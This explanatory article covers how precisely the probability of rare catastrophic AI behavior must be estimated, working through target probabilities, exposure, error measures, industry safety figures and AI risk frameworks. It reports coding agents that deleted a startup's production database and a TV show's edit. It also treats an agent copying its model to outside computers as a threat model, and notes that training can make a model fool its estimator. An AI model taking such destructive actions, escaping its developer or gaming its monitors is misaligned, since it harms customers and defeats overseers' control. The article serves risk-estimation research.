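# How precisely the probability of catastrophic AI behavior must be estimated

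## What is being estimated

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and usually draws the next one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can lead to different replies. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run code, edit files or send commands to other companies' servers. Estimating the probability of catastrophic behavior means working out how often a particular system, used in a particular way, will do some specified thing its operator cannot accept.

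Developers usually test for such behavior before release, but on far fewer queries than the model will receive in use. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of the company's own research, compares thousands of test examples with billions of queries a day. A failure that happens once in ten million queries will probably not appear in a test of that size, but at a billion queries a day it will happen about a hundred times daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) predicts that events nobody saw during development will become prominent in deployment.

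These probabilities are frequencies, at least in principle, because someone could run the system enough times and count how often the behavior occurs. Researchers and forecasters also give figures for the chance that AI will bring disaster on society within some number of years, but those are personal judgments about a future that will happen once. The methods for estimating rare failures don't apply to them because there is no trial to repeat.

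### The event and the detector

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give a formal definition. They take a distribution D of inputs x, a model M that turns each input into an output M(x), and a property C that equals 1 if the output counts as the behavior in question and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

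In any one trial, the event either happens or does not. For an agent, a trial may be a long run of steps, and the event may depend on all of them. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose tool calls, taken together, delete important data. They point out that it is clear whether this happened, but no natural score measures how close a harmless run came to it.

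C is the detector, which may be a rule, a person or another model, and researchers choose very different ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge model to score each reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counts a reply as harmful at 0.75 or above. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) counts every reply that the judge does not label safe and coherent, so gibberish is a failure too. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models will explain how to make dangerous substances. For most of its experiments, it computes the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less computation than sampling whole replies and judging them. These detectors would give different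 failure probabilities for the same model and inputs, all of them correct, because each is the probability that its own detector fires. Detectors also make mistakes, which matter more as p shrinks.

The example used throughout is a coding agent that takes one billion actions a year across all its customers, where an action is one command the agent issues. Its operator will tolerate the agent irreversibly destroying a customer's data once a year on average. Dividing one event by one billion actions gives a target probability, p*, of 10^-9 per action. The numbers are hypothetical, and how an operator might arrive at such a tolerance is a separate question.

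Some researchers would not call a lost database a catastrophe. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* reserves the word for behavior that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. It treats a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic, and losing a database is less serious than that. The arithmetic is nevertheless the same for any event that a detector can recognize.

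The word "irreversible" changes the count a good deal. In 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for rental businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the deletion took a single call to the cloud provider, Railway, and that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. The PocketOS deletion therefore does not count as a failure by the definition in the running case. The incident in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* probably does, because the agent reportedly wiped a finished season from a production server, destroying months of work.

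So the probability of the behavior and the probability of the catastrophe are different numbers:

Pr(permanent loss) = Pr(deletion) × Pr(no recovery, given a deletion).

Suppose that hosting companies restore 99 of every 100 deleted databases. The agent could then delete data with probability 10^-7 per action, or a hundred times a year, and still meet a target of 10^-9 per action for permanent loss. Testers can measure the probability of deletion by running the agent in a sandbox. The probability that deleted data is restored depends on other people's backups, and it can change while the model stays the same. Railway, for example, revised its deletion policies within days of the PocketOS incident.

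### Chance over inputs and chance over outputs

In Wu and Hilton's experiments, only the input is random. They run their models at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so a given input either always produces the target output or never does. Yang and colleagues hold one input fixed and ask how often the random choice of tokens leads to the event. Jones and colleagues include both sources of randomness. They define the elicitation probability of a query, p(x), as the share of replies to that query that show the behavior, and study how p(x) varies across queries. The overall failure probability is the average of p(x) over the distribution D.

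Two coding agents can have the same average probability of a deletion per action, p = 10^-9, and still fail in different ways. Suppose the first agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of a deletion in every situation, while the second always causes a deletion in one situation in a billion and never in any other. Over a year of fresh situations, the two would cause about the same number of deletions, but they would behave quite differently in tests. Running the second agent a million times on one situation would show only whether that situation leads to a deletion. A customer who came across a bad situation and tried again would lose data again.

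Real models lie somewhere in between. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, StrongREJECT, and compared the single answer produced by always choosing the most likely token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers to the same request. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer rose from 1.6% with the single answer to 74.0% with the samples. For Olmo-3-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Low but nonzero probabilities are therefore common, at least for harmful requests; the experiment has little bearing on ordinary ones. They also found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An estimate from one input is therefore a poor guide to the average over D, and the average over one D may not hold for another.

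### Units and exposure

"One in a million" means nothing until someone names the unit. If a trial fails with probability p, it passes with probability 1-p. A run of k independent trials passes with probability (1-p)^k, so the chance of at least one failure in the run is

1-(1-p)^k.

When kp is well below 1, this is very nearly kp. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the coding agent writes 200 tokens per action, takes 50 actions per task and carries out 500 tasks a year for each user. The table shows what a failure probability of one in a million means for each unit it could refer to.

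| "One in a million" per | Chance of failure per task | Chance of at least one failure per user-year |
|---|---|---|
| Token | about 1 in 100 | 99.3% |
| Action | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 40 |
| Task | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |
| User-year | 1 in 500 million | 1 in a million |

The same phrase can describe near-certain failure within the year or a risk that most users would ignore, depending on the unit. For agents, the sensible unit is usually the action or the task, since a deletion may take several commands and no single token constitutes the failure. At 50 actions per task and 500 tasks per user-year, a target of 10^-9 per action is equivalent to 5 × 10^-8 per task, or 2.5 × 10^-5 per user-year.

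Exposure, N, is the number of trials over the period that a decision covers, here one billion actions. People often confuse the expected number of failures, Np, with the chance of at least one failure, 1-(1-p)^N. The two are nearly equal when Np is small, but at p = 10^-9 and N = 10^9 the expected number is 1, while the chance of at least one is 0.63. An agent that exactly meets the operator's target would have no failures in a little more than one year in three, and would destroy data at least twice in about one year in four. Angell and colleagues confuse the two quantities in a footnote. For a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, they treat the chance of at least one harmful output as roughly Np, which gives 1. That is the expected number of harmful outputs, but the chance of at least one is 0.63.

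The two quantities also rest on different assumptions. Np holds whether or not the failures are independent, but 1-(1-p)^N requires independence. Broadwater models each reply as an independent trial but calls this a practical approximation, because shared model state or a fault in the serving system can link one reply to the next. Suppose the agent's deletions came only in batches of a thousand, each set off by a faulty software update. The average could still be one deletion a year, but the chance of any deletion in a given year would be about one in a thousand. When trials are independent but have different probabilities, Jones and colleagues calculate the probability of at least one failure by multiplying the individual chances of passing and subtracting the product from 1. The expected number of failures is then the sum of the individual failure probabilities.

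### Three kinds of error

An estimate p̂ of the true probability p has an absolute error of |p̂-p| and a relative error of |p̂-p|/p. Its order-of-magnitude error, |log10(p̂/p)|, is the number of factors of ten between p̂ and p. Someone who asks for a "precise" estimate might want any of these errors to be small.

The choice between absolute and logarithmic error hardly matters for common events, but for rare ones it decides whether an estimate looks good or useless. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) compare a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time with one that succeeds 99.999% of the time. The success rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which many benchmark tables would round away, but the first system fails a hundred times as often. Jones and colleagues report both kinds of error because absolute error picks up mistakes about large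 probabilities, while logarithmic error picks up mistakes about small ones.

For the coding agent, suppose that the true failure probability is exactly 10^-9 per action.

| Estimate | Absolute error | Relative error | Order-of-magnitude error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^-9 | 100% | infinite |
| 10^-10 | 9 × 10^-10 | 90% | 1 |
| 2 × 10^-9 | 10^-9 | 100% | 0.3 |
| 10^-8 | 9 × 10^-9 | 900% | 1 |
| 10^-6 | about 10^-6 | 99,900% | 3 |

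If the true probability is 10^-9, the estimates zero and 2 × 10^-9 have the same absolute error, 10^-9, which would be very small for most other measurements. They also have the same relative error, 100%, but an operator could use only the second estimate. Relative error fails to separate them because an underestimate can never be wrong by more than 100%, however far below the truth it falls. The difference appears on a logarithmic scale, where 2 × 10^-9 is off by a factor of two and zero is infinitely far off.

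A test will usually return an estimate of zero. If the agent's true failure probability were 10^-7, a test of one million actions would find no deletions nine times in ten, yet the agent would go on to destroy data a hundred times a year. Wu and Hilton point out that a sample average of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. Yang and colleagues therefore score a zero estimate as infinitely wrong. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) prefer a large but finite penalty, so that methods that sometimes return zero can still be compared. Both groups consider a zero estimate a failure of the method.

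All of these errors belong to a point estimate, a single best guess at p. An upper confidence bound is instead a value computed from the test results by a rule that puts it above the true probability in a stated share of repeated tests, commonly 95%. The 95% describes how often the rule works over many tests, not the probability that p lies below the bound from any one test. After one million actions without a deletion, the point estimate is zero, but the usual 95% bound is about 3 × 10^-6. If p were that high, a million actions would pass without a deletion only one time in twenty. A billion actions a year would then destroy about 3,000 databases, and the test cannot rule out that rate with more than 95% confidence.

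## How small the target probability is

A target probability starts from a harm and a judgment about how often that harm is tolerable. Call the tolerated number of catastrophes per year F. The exposure, N, is here the number of trials in a year, and c is the chance that one occurrence of the behavior leads to the catastrophe. In an average year the system causes N × p × c catastrophes. That number stays at or below F only if p stays at or below

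p* = F / (N × c).

Operators can count N from their logs. F is a value judgment and can't be measured, and c depends mostly on what people and other systems do after the model has acted. In the earlier example, c was the 1 in 100 chance that a hosting company fails to restore a deleted database.

### From a tolerable harm to a target

Suppose a chatbot answers one billion prompts a day, or 3.65 × 10^11 a year. The behavior is a usable answer to a request for help with an attack, and the catastrophe is an attack that kills more than 50 people. California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most capable models, uses the same death toll in its definition of catastrophic risk (Jackson, Raman et al., *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Suppose the public would accept one such attack with the chatbot's help every hundred years, so F is 0.01.

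If every harmful answer led to an attack, the target would be 0.01 / (3.65 × 10^11), or 2.7 × 10^-14 per prompt. But most people who get such an answer will be curious, testing the model, or unable to act on it. If one answer in 10,000 leads to an attack, c is 10^-4 and the target rises to 2.7 × 10^-10, which allows about a hundred harmful answers a year.

For the coding agent, the event is the loss itself, so c is 1 and the formula gives the target already stated, 10^-9 per action. The operator could instead set a target for deletions, whether or not anyone restores the data. If hosting companies failed to restore only one deleted database in 10,000, the formula would allow a deletion probability of 10^-5 per action, or 10,000 deletions a year. Few customers would tolerate that, even if they nearly always got their data back. A recoverable deletion is also a harm, with its own tolerable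 frequency. When one behavior can lead to several harms, the operator has to calculate a target for each and use the smallest.

The operator might also want something stricter than an average of one loss a year, such as a chance of at most 1% that any loss happens in a given year. If failures are independent, the target then solves 1-(1-p)^N = 0.01, which gives

p* = 1-0.99^(1/N) ≈ 0.01/N = 10^-11 per action.

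That is a hundred times smaller than before, and it corresponds to an average of one loss a century.

Some behavior is so bad that a model's operator will not accept a single occurrence. Taken literally, that makes both F and p* zero, which no language model can achieve if it samples its tokens in the ordinary way. Unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens, every token has some probability at every step, and so does every possible output, including the worst one. Someone therefore has to decide what small, nonzero chance of the behavior ever happening is acceptable.

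Suppose an AI developer lets agents work on its own training systems and wants at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that any of them ever copies the model to outside computers and keeps it running there. If the agents take a billion actions a year for ten years, N is 10^10 and the target is 10^-14 per action. This target treats any single escape as intolerable, which means setting c at 1. The developer could argue for a smaller c on the grounds that somebody would nearly always find the escaped copy and shut it down. At c = 10^-4, the target would be 10^-10. The tolerance may also have to cover several companies, since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on more than one developer. If ten developers ran such agents and shared the 1 in 10,000 equally, each would have to reach 10^-15 with c at 1.

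| Case | Tolerance | Exposure | Target if c = 1 | Target if c = 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that helps with a deadly attack | One attack in 100 years | 3.65 × 10^11 prompts a year | 2.7 × 10^-14 | 2.7 × 10^-10 |
| Coding agent, average loss | One loss a year | 10^9 actions a year | 10^-9 | 10^-5 |
| Coding agent, any loss | 1% chance in a year | 10^9 actions a year | 10^-11 | 10^-7 |
| Agent that escapes its developer | 1 in 10,000 over ten years | 10^10 actions in all | 10^-14 | 10^-10 |

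Two people who agree on the tolerable harm and the amount of use can still set target probabilities 10,000 times apart because they disagree about c. This disagreement is hard to settle by testing the model, because a test covers only the model's abilities. Jackson and colleagues stress that the risks they study depend on how those abilities interact with the people who misuse the model and the weaknesses of their targets.

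### How much use a target has to cover

Researchers give round numbers for usage. Jones and colleagues mention billions of queries a day, and Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a future in which more than a billion users run agents at the same time. If each of a billion users gave an agent one task a day, at 50 actions a task, the agents would take 1.8 × 10^13 actions a year. A failure probability of 10^-9 per action, which is low enough for the coding agent, would then lead to about 18,000 catastrophes a year. To keep the average to one a year, the probability would have to be about 5 × 10^-14 per action.

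Because N is in the denominator, the target shrinks as a product becomes popular. A model that just meets its target at release will exceed it by a factor of ten once traffic has grown tenfold, even though the model hasn't changed. Operators therefore need to forecast traffic as well as measure it.

Operators can also shrink N by counting only the trials in which the event could happen. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 actions the coding agent takes have no access to customers' data. The rest number a million a year, so their target is 10^-6 per action instead of 10^-9. The overall requirement is the same, but testers no longer have to spend nearly all their trials on actions that could do no harm. This works only if the operator has a reliable rule for telling the two kinds of action apart. If the rule misclassifies, say, a test script that clears a live database as a side effect, testers will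 not have tested the actions that cause the losses.

### Failures that arrive together

The 1% limit on the chance of any loss in a year assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. The copies share weights, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead others. They may also receive the same faulty update or read each other's messages.

The batches of a thousand deletions in the earlier example can be replaced with batches of any size m. If the batches are independent and the average stays at one lost database a year, there are 1/m batches a year on average, and the chance of a year with no deletions is e^(-1/m).

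| Customers hit at once (m) | Average losses a year | Chance of a year with none | Average time between incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 1 year |
| 10 | 1 | 90% | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% | 1,000 years |

With batches of a thousand, the operator would almost certainly see no failures during the product's lifetime. If one did occur, a thousand customers would lose their data at once.

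This makes the 1% limit a poor guide on its own. If losses come one at a time, it requires a failure probability of 10^-11 per action. If they come a thousand at a time, one batch a century satisfies it, which averages ten losses a year, or 10^-8 per action. That is ten times the operator's original target. The limit becomes laxer as each incident hits more customers, when it should become stricter.

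An operator who worries about the worst incident needs a separate limit on large incidents. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposed treating the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. Applying that limit to the chatbot, instead of one attack in a hundred years, would make its target 50 times smaller.

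### Numerical targets in other industries

Engineers in some industries have worked to numerical targets for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed 10^-9 per flight hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) traces this figure to Federal Aviation Administration guidance from 1988. The figure applies to each failure condition, such as a complete loss of control, not to the aircraft as a whole.

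The European Union Aviation Safety Agency explains in its guidance that serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs should therefore have no more than one serious accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million flight hours. The agency assumes that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions and allots each a hundredth of that total, or 10^-9 per flight hour. The coding agent's operator would have to divide its overall target in the same way, so if there were ten separate ways of losing data and each got an equal share, the target for each would be 10^-10 per action.

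IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At the highest level, the standard allows a system that works continuously a probability of dangerous failure between 10^-9 and 10^-8 per hour. For a system that acts only in an emergency, such as an automatic shutdown, it allows a probability of failing when needed between 10^-5 and 10^-4.

In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 10^-4 per reactor-year for core damage, meaning severe overheating of the fuel, and 10^-5 for a large early release of radioactivity. A plant that just meets both benchmarks would have one large early release for every ten core-damage accidents, and this ratio is a value of c.

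The Health and Safety Executive also sets limits for individuals. It considers a yearly risk of death intolerable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million for both. Between these limits, employers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Ziosi and colleagues also report the figures 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million for deaths from British nuclear plants, but per plant-year.

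| Field | Event | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and European aviation | One catastrophic failure condition | 10^-9 | Flight hour |
| IEC 61508, highest level, continuous use | Dangerous failure of a safety system | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | Hour |
| IEC 61508, highest level, emergency use | Failure to act when needed | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | Demand |
| US nuclear power | Core damage | 10^-4 | Reactor-year |
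| British workplaces | Death of a given worker | 10^-3 | Year |
| British public | Death of a given person | 10^-4 | Year |

The coding agent's target is 10^-9 per action, while the aviation limit is 10^-9 per hour. If a running copy of the agent takes an action every ten seconds, or 360 an hour, its target is equivalent to 3.6 × 10^-7 per hour, which is 360 times the aviation limit. To match that limit, the agent would have to reach 2.8 × 10^-12 per action.

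It is even less clear what should count as a reactor. If the whole service is one plant, a limit of 10^-4 a year spread over a billion actions comes to 10^-13 per action. If the operator runs a thousand copies and treats each as a plant, every copy takes a million actions a year and the target is 10^-10 per action. Someone borrowing a target from nuclear power could defend either figure, and they differ by a factor of 1,000.

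The numbers also apply only to particular harms. If the agent has 10,000 customers and destroys one customer's data a year, each customer's risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. That equals the British limit for the public, but that limit is for the risk of death. Nobody has established how many lost databases are as bad as one death, so the limit can't be used to judge whether the risk of data loss is acceptable.

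Other industries can also support their figures with methods that AI developers can't yet use. Analysts for the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe, broke a nuclear accident into smaller events, such as the failure of particular components, gave each a probability, and combined them. This works when engineers can list the ways a plant might fail and put bounds on them. Jackson and colleagues argue that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) doesn't meet that condition, because the models work in open-ended settings and their decision-making is opaque. So even an operator who converted the units correctly would lack the usual way to show that the agent met the target.

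### Thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made an early case for numerical limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Most developers had adopted capability thresholds, which define the capabilities at which a company adds safeguards or holds back a release. Koessler and colleagues proposed also using risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. In their example, the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points, but they gave no value for either amount. Because they doubted that anyone could yet estimate such risks reliably, they advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

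The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) convened experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, who favored numerical risk tiers, with systematic qualitative analysis where numerical estimates are inadequate. But Schuett, Choi and colleagues wrote in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate.

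Researchers have since worked more on how to produce the estimates, and Jackson and colleagues compare two methods. In the scenario method, analysts take a route to harm, such as a particular kind of cyberattack, and estimate how often people attempt it, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attempt does. They start from historical data without AI, then ask experts how far a model with given benchmark scores would raise each number. A simulation combines the experts' ranges into a range for yearly damage. The calculation is the same multiplication as N × p × c, with c broken into steps.

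The other method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each depends on those that feed into it. Safeguards can be variables too, so analysts can calculate how much one lowers the chance of crossing a threshold. The result could trigger a pause or an audit. But a standard network cannot represent feedback, such as defenders adapting to attackers, and the number of probabilities it requires as inputs can grow exponentially as it gets more complex.

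Regulators have not specified a tolerable probability. Developers can sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they may use words such as "moderate" or "unlikely" instead of numbers. They must also apply a safety margin and define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must be defined in terms of the model's capabilities and may also include risk estimates. The code's measure on accepting risks gives no figure for a tolerable probability or for the margin. Developers choose the level of risk they find acceptable, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains, but they must set it before deciding on a release.

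The laboratories' own frameworks also mostly use words rather than numbers. According to Ziosi and colleagues, some developers, including OpenAI and Meta, link their capability thresholds to general scenarios of harm, which mainly captures whether a harm is possible. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's July 2026 policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" with a model's help, but it does not put a number on "significantly".

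xAI did give a probability per trial in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. The company's condition for release was that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The figure applies only to dangerous requests, so its meaning for the public depends on how common those are. If one prompt in a million were such a request, a chatbot that just met the condition and received a billion prompts a day would give about 50 forbidden answers a day. The chatbot in the worked example could give only about a hundred a year, even with c at 10^-4.

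Anthropic's risk reports also state their overall judgments in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considers the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and calls it "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic judged the overall risk from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". That August it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The change could mean that the risk doubled or that it rose a thousandfold.

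Describing probabilities in words causes more trouble when the probabilities have to be multiplied. The LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains how Anthropic's August report splits misalignment risk into several types and treats each as a product of factors. For the kinds of misalignment that Anthropic has already seen, the post lists one factor as high and two as low. If "low" can mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the product of the two low factors alone could be between 10^-4 and 10^-8.

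Reviewers can still challenge a rating expressed in words. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 case that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR objected to the rigor of the argument and to Anthropic's reading of its test results, but it had no stated probability to compare those results with.

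### The dispute over numbers

Unlike a capability threshold, a numerical target accounts for how much a model is used. Two identical models have the same capabilities, but if one handles a thousand times as many prompts, it will cause about a thousand times as many failures. Testers can also use the target to work out how large a test they need, because the smaller the target, the more trials without a failure they need to support a claim that the model meets it.

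A fixed number also guards against gradual increases in risk. Ziosi and colleagues write that many developers now judge marginal risk, the difference in risk between a new model and a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth could be 2.6 times as risky as the model the company started from. Comparing each release with the same p* would reveal this increase.

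The main objection is that the estimates are not good enough to compare with a target. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts struggle to give informed judgments when they have no earlier data to calibrate on, and that developers and victims report incidents selectively. Analysts usually assume that the quantities in their risk models are independent, mostly for convenience. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, and a model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that might be correlated. Some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, are hard to express as a probability at all. A target also covers only the events that somebody listed, so a developer could meet every target and still cause a catastrophe that nobody listed.

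Most of these objections apply equally to ratings in words. A developer who calls a risk "very low" has also guessed at c and at unlisted failures, and readers can't see those guesses. The stronger worry is that people will trust a number more than they should. Publishing a range, along with the assumed values of F, N and c, would reduce that danger, but a range as wide as the one for c in the chatbot example could support almost any decision.

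A target probability is therefore more useful for some harms than for others. The coding agent's operator can count actions, measure deletions in a sandbox and look up how often hosting companies restored the data, and then only has to decide how many losses are tolerable. For the chatbot, c depends on how many of the people who ask about weapons mean to use them and would succeed. Attacks that kill more than 50 people are too rare for anyone to learn this from records, and experiments can't measure it either.

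## How accurate the estimate has to be

An operator who has set a target probability only needs to know whether the failure probability is above or below that target. The accuracy required therefore depends on how far the failure probability is from the target.

### From the decision to the precision

Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit B over some period, that it runs N trials in that period, and that each failure does harm L, measured in the same units as B. The expected number of failures is Np, so the expected harm is NpL. Release does more good than harm if NpL is less than B, or

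p < B / (NL).

The right-hand side is a target probability, which implies a tolerable number of failures equal to B/L, the benefit divided by the loss per failure. If the coding agent is worth $100 million a year to its customers and each lost database costs $1 million, the operator breaks even at 100 losses a year, or a probability of 10^-7 per action. The rule gives the target of 10^-9 only if one loss does as much harm as the agent does good in a year. An operator may still have good reasons to set a stricter target than break-even. The customers who lose their data may not be the ones who gain most from the agent, and if a safer version is a few months away, B is only the benefit of using the agent for those months.

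Doctors have used a similar rule since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient. *The threshold model revisited* explains that the rule compares the expected utility of the two choices, so the threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. A doctor treats when the probability of disease is above the threshold, whereas an operator releases an AI system when the probability of catastrophe is below it.

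If an estimate may be wrong by up to a factor of k in either direction, the true probability is between the estimate divided by k and the estimate multiplied by k. The estimate is accurate enough to make the decision if the target is outside that range.

| Estimate | Possible error | Range for p | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | Factor of 100 | 10^-11 to 10^-7 | 10^-6 | Release |
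| 5 × 10^-10 | Factor of 3 | 1.7 × 10^-10 to 1.5 × 10^-9 | 10^-9 | Unsettled |
| 10^-6 | Factor of 100 | 10^-8 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 | Hold back |

An estimate that may be off by a factor of 100 is good enough for a target of 10^-6, while a much more precise one isn't good enough for a target of 10^-9 because it is too close to the target to show whether the risk is above or below it. Nuclear regulators make the same check. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NUREG 1855 training course*, someone who compares a plant's estimated risk with an acceptance guideline needs to know whether the uncertainties could change the result.

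When the target is inside the range of plausible values for p, the operator should compare it with the average of those values, weighted by how likely each one is, because expected harm is proportional to p. The largest values dominate this average. If p is equally likely to be 10^-11, 10^-9 or 10^-7, the average is 3.4 × 10^-8, or 34 times the middle value. With a target of 10^-8, the operator should hold the system back even though the middle value is a tenth of the target.

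### When another test is worth its price

A further test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes this point about medical tests. Economists call the expected gain from better decisions the value of information.

In the table's unsettled case, suppose that p is equally likely to be 1.7 × 10^-10, 5 × 10^-10 or 1.5 × 10^-9. To match the target of 10^-9, suppose also that the agent's yearly benefit and the harm from one loss are both $100 million. Depending on p, releasing the agent gains $83 million, gains $50 million or loses $50 million. The average gain is $28 million, so the operator should release the agent if no further test is possible. A perfect test would avoid the one-in-three chance of losing $50 million, so it is worth about $17 million.

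Real tests are worth less. A test of a million actions has only about a 1 in 1,400 chance of finding a failure, so it is worth about $12,000. With a test of a billion actions, the operator would still release the agent after no failures or one, but would hold it back after two or more. That test is worth about $5.5 million, so it pays for itself only if running and checking each action costs less than about half a cent. If it also delays the release by a month, the operator loses another $2.3 million in expected net benefit.

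In the first row of the table, every plausible value of p is below the target, so no test could change the decision. Doctors face the same situation when a disease is very unlikely or very likely. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two further thresholds from Pauker and Kassirer's work. A doctor rules out the disease without a test if its probability is below the lower threshold, treats without a test if it is above the upper one, and tests only if it is in between.

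All of this assumes that the operator knows how wrong the estimate may be, and repeating the estimate is a poor way to find out. Parulekar and Liu ran their estimator, GA-AMLS, which splits a rare event into more common steps, five times on each of 264 rare outputs of small language models. The five estimates typically differed by a factor of about 1.3 or less. But the errors varied much more from one output to another, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the inputs. An operator who judged the accuracy from repeated runs would have been far too confident.

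### What each use requires

An operator needs only an upper bound on p to certify that p is below a limit. An overestimate is safe, but it can lead the operator to reject systems that meet the limit. If a method's bound is typically 100 times the true probability, the coding agent needs a failure probability of 10^-11 to pass at a target of 10^-9. The operator would reject an agent at 10^-10, although it is ten times safer than required.

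When developers compare two models, any error that both estimates share cancels out. If a method overestimates both probabilities by a factor of 50, the safer model still has the lower estimate. Errors that differ between the two estimates can reverse their order. If the true probabilities are 10^-9 and 3 × 10^-9, the developers can be sure of the right order only if each estimate is within a factor of about 1.7, the square root of 3. If the probabilities differ by a factor of 10,000, each estimate can be off by a factor of almost 100. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) suggests using estimates this way, to select models that have little chance of catastrophe on inputs designed to provoke it.

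A team that ranks prompts or types of failure for repair can tolerate getting two nearly equal problems in the wrong order, because fixing the slightly less serious one first does little harm. But it needs an estimator whose errors are consistent. Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which works from a network's internal activations, tends to overestimate. In Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs, however, its errors had a standard deviation across outputs of 0.6 to 1.8 orders of magnitude, smaller than that of GA-AMLS. That could make QLD the better choice for ranking, although it overestimates the rarest events most and so ranks them too high. Estimates of zero distort the ranking more, because every failure the method could not find ends up tied for last place.

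Developers could also use the estimate as a training signal. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which one process searches for input distributions on which the model is likely to cause a catastrophe, while training makes a catastrophe less likely on those distributions. The essay *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former researcher at the center, points out that the estimate then doesn't have to be a real probability, just a number that training can reduce. Even if every estimate were a thousand times too high, training to reduce it could still make a catastrophe less likely.

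Training is more demanding in another way, because it favors any change that lowers the estimate, even if the change only makes the estimator wrong. An estimator that is accurate for ordinary models may therefore fail for a model trained against it. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls for an "adversarially robust" estimator, one that remains accurate under this pressure. Developers who train a model against an estimate should not rely on that estimate to certify the model afterward.

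### Telling a deceptive model from a benign one

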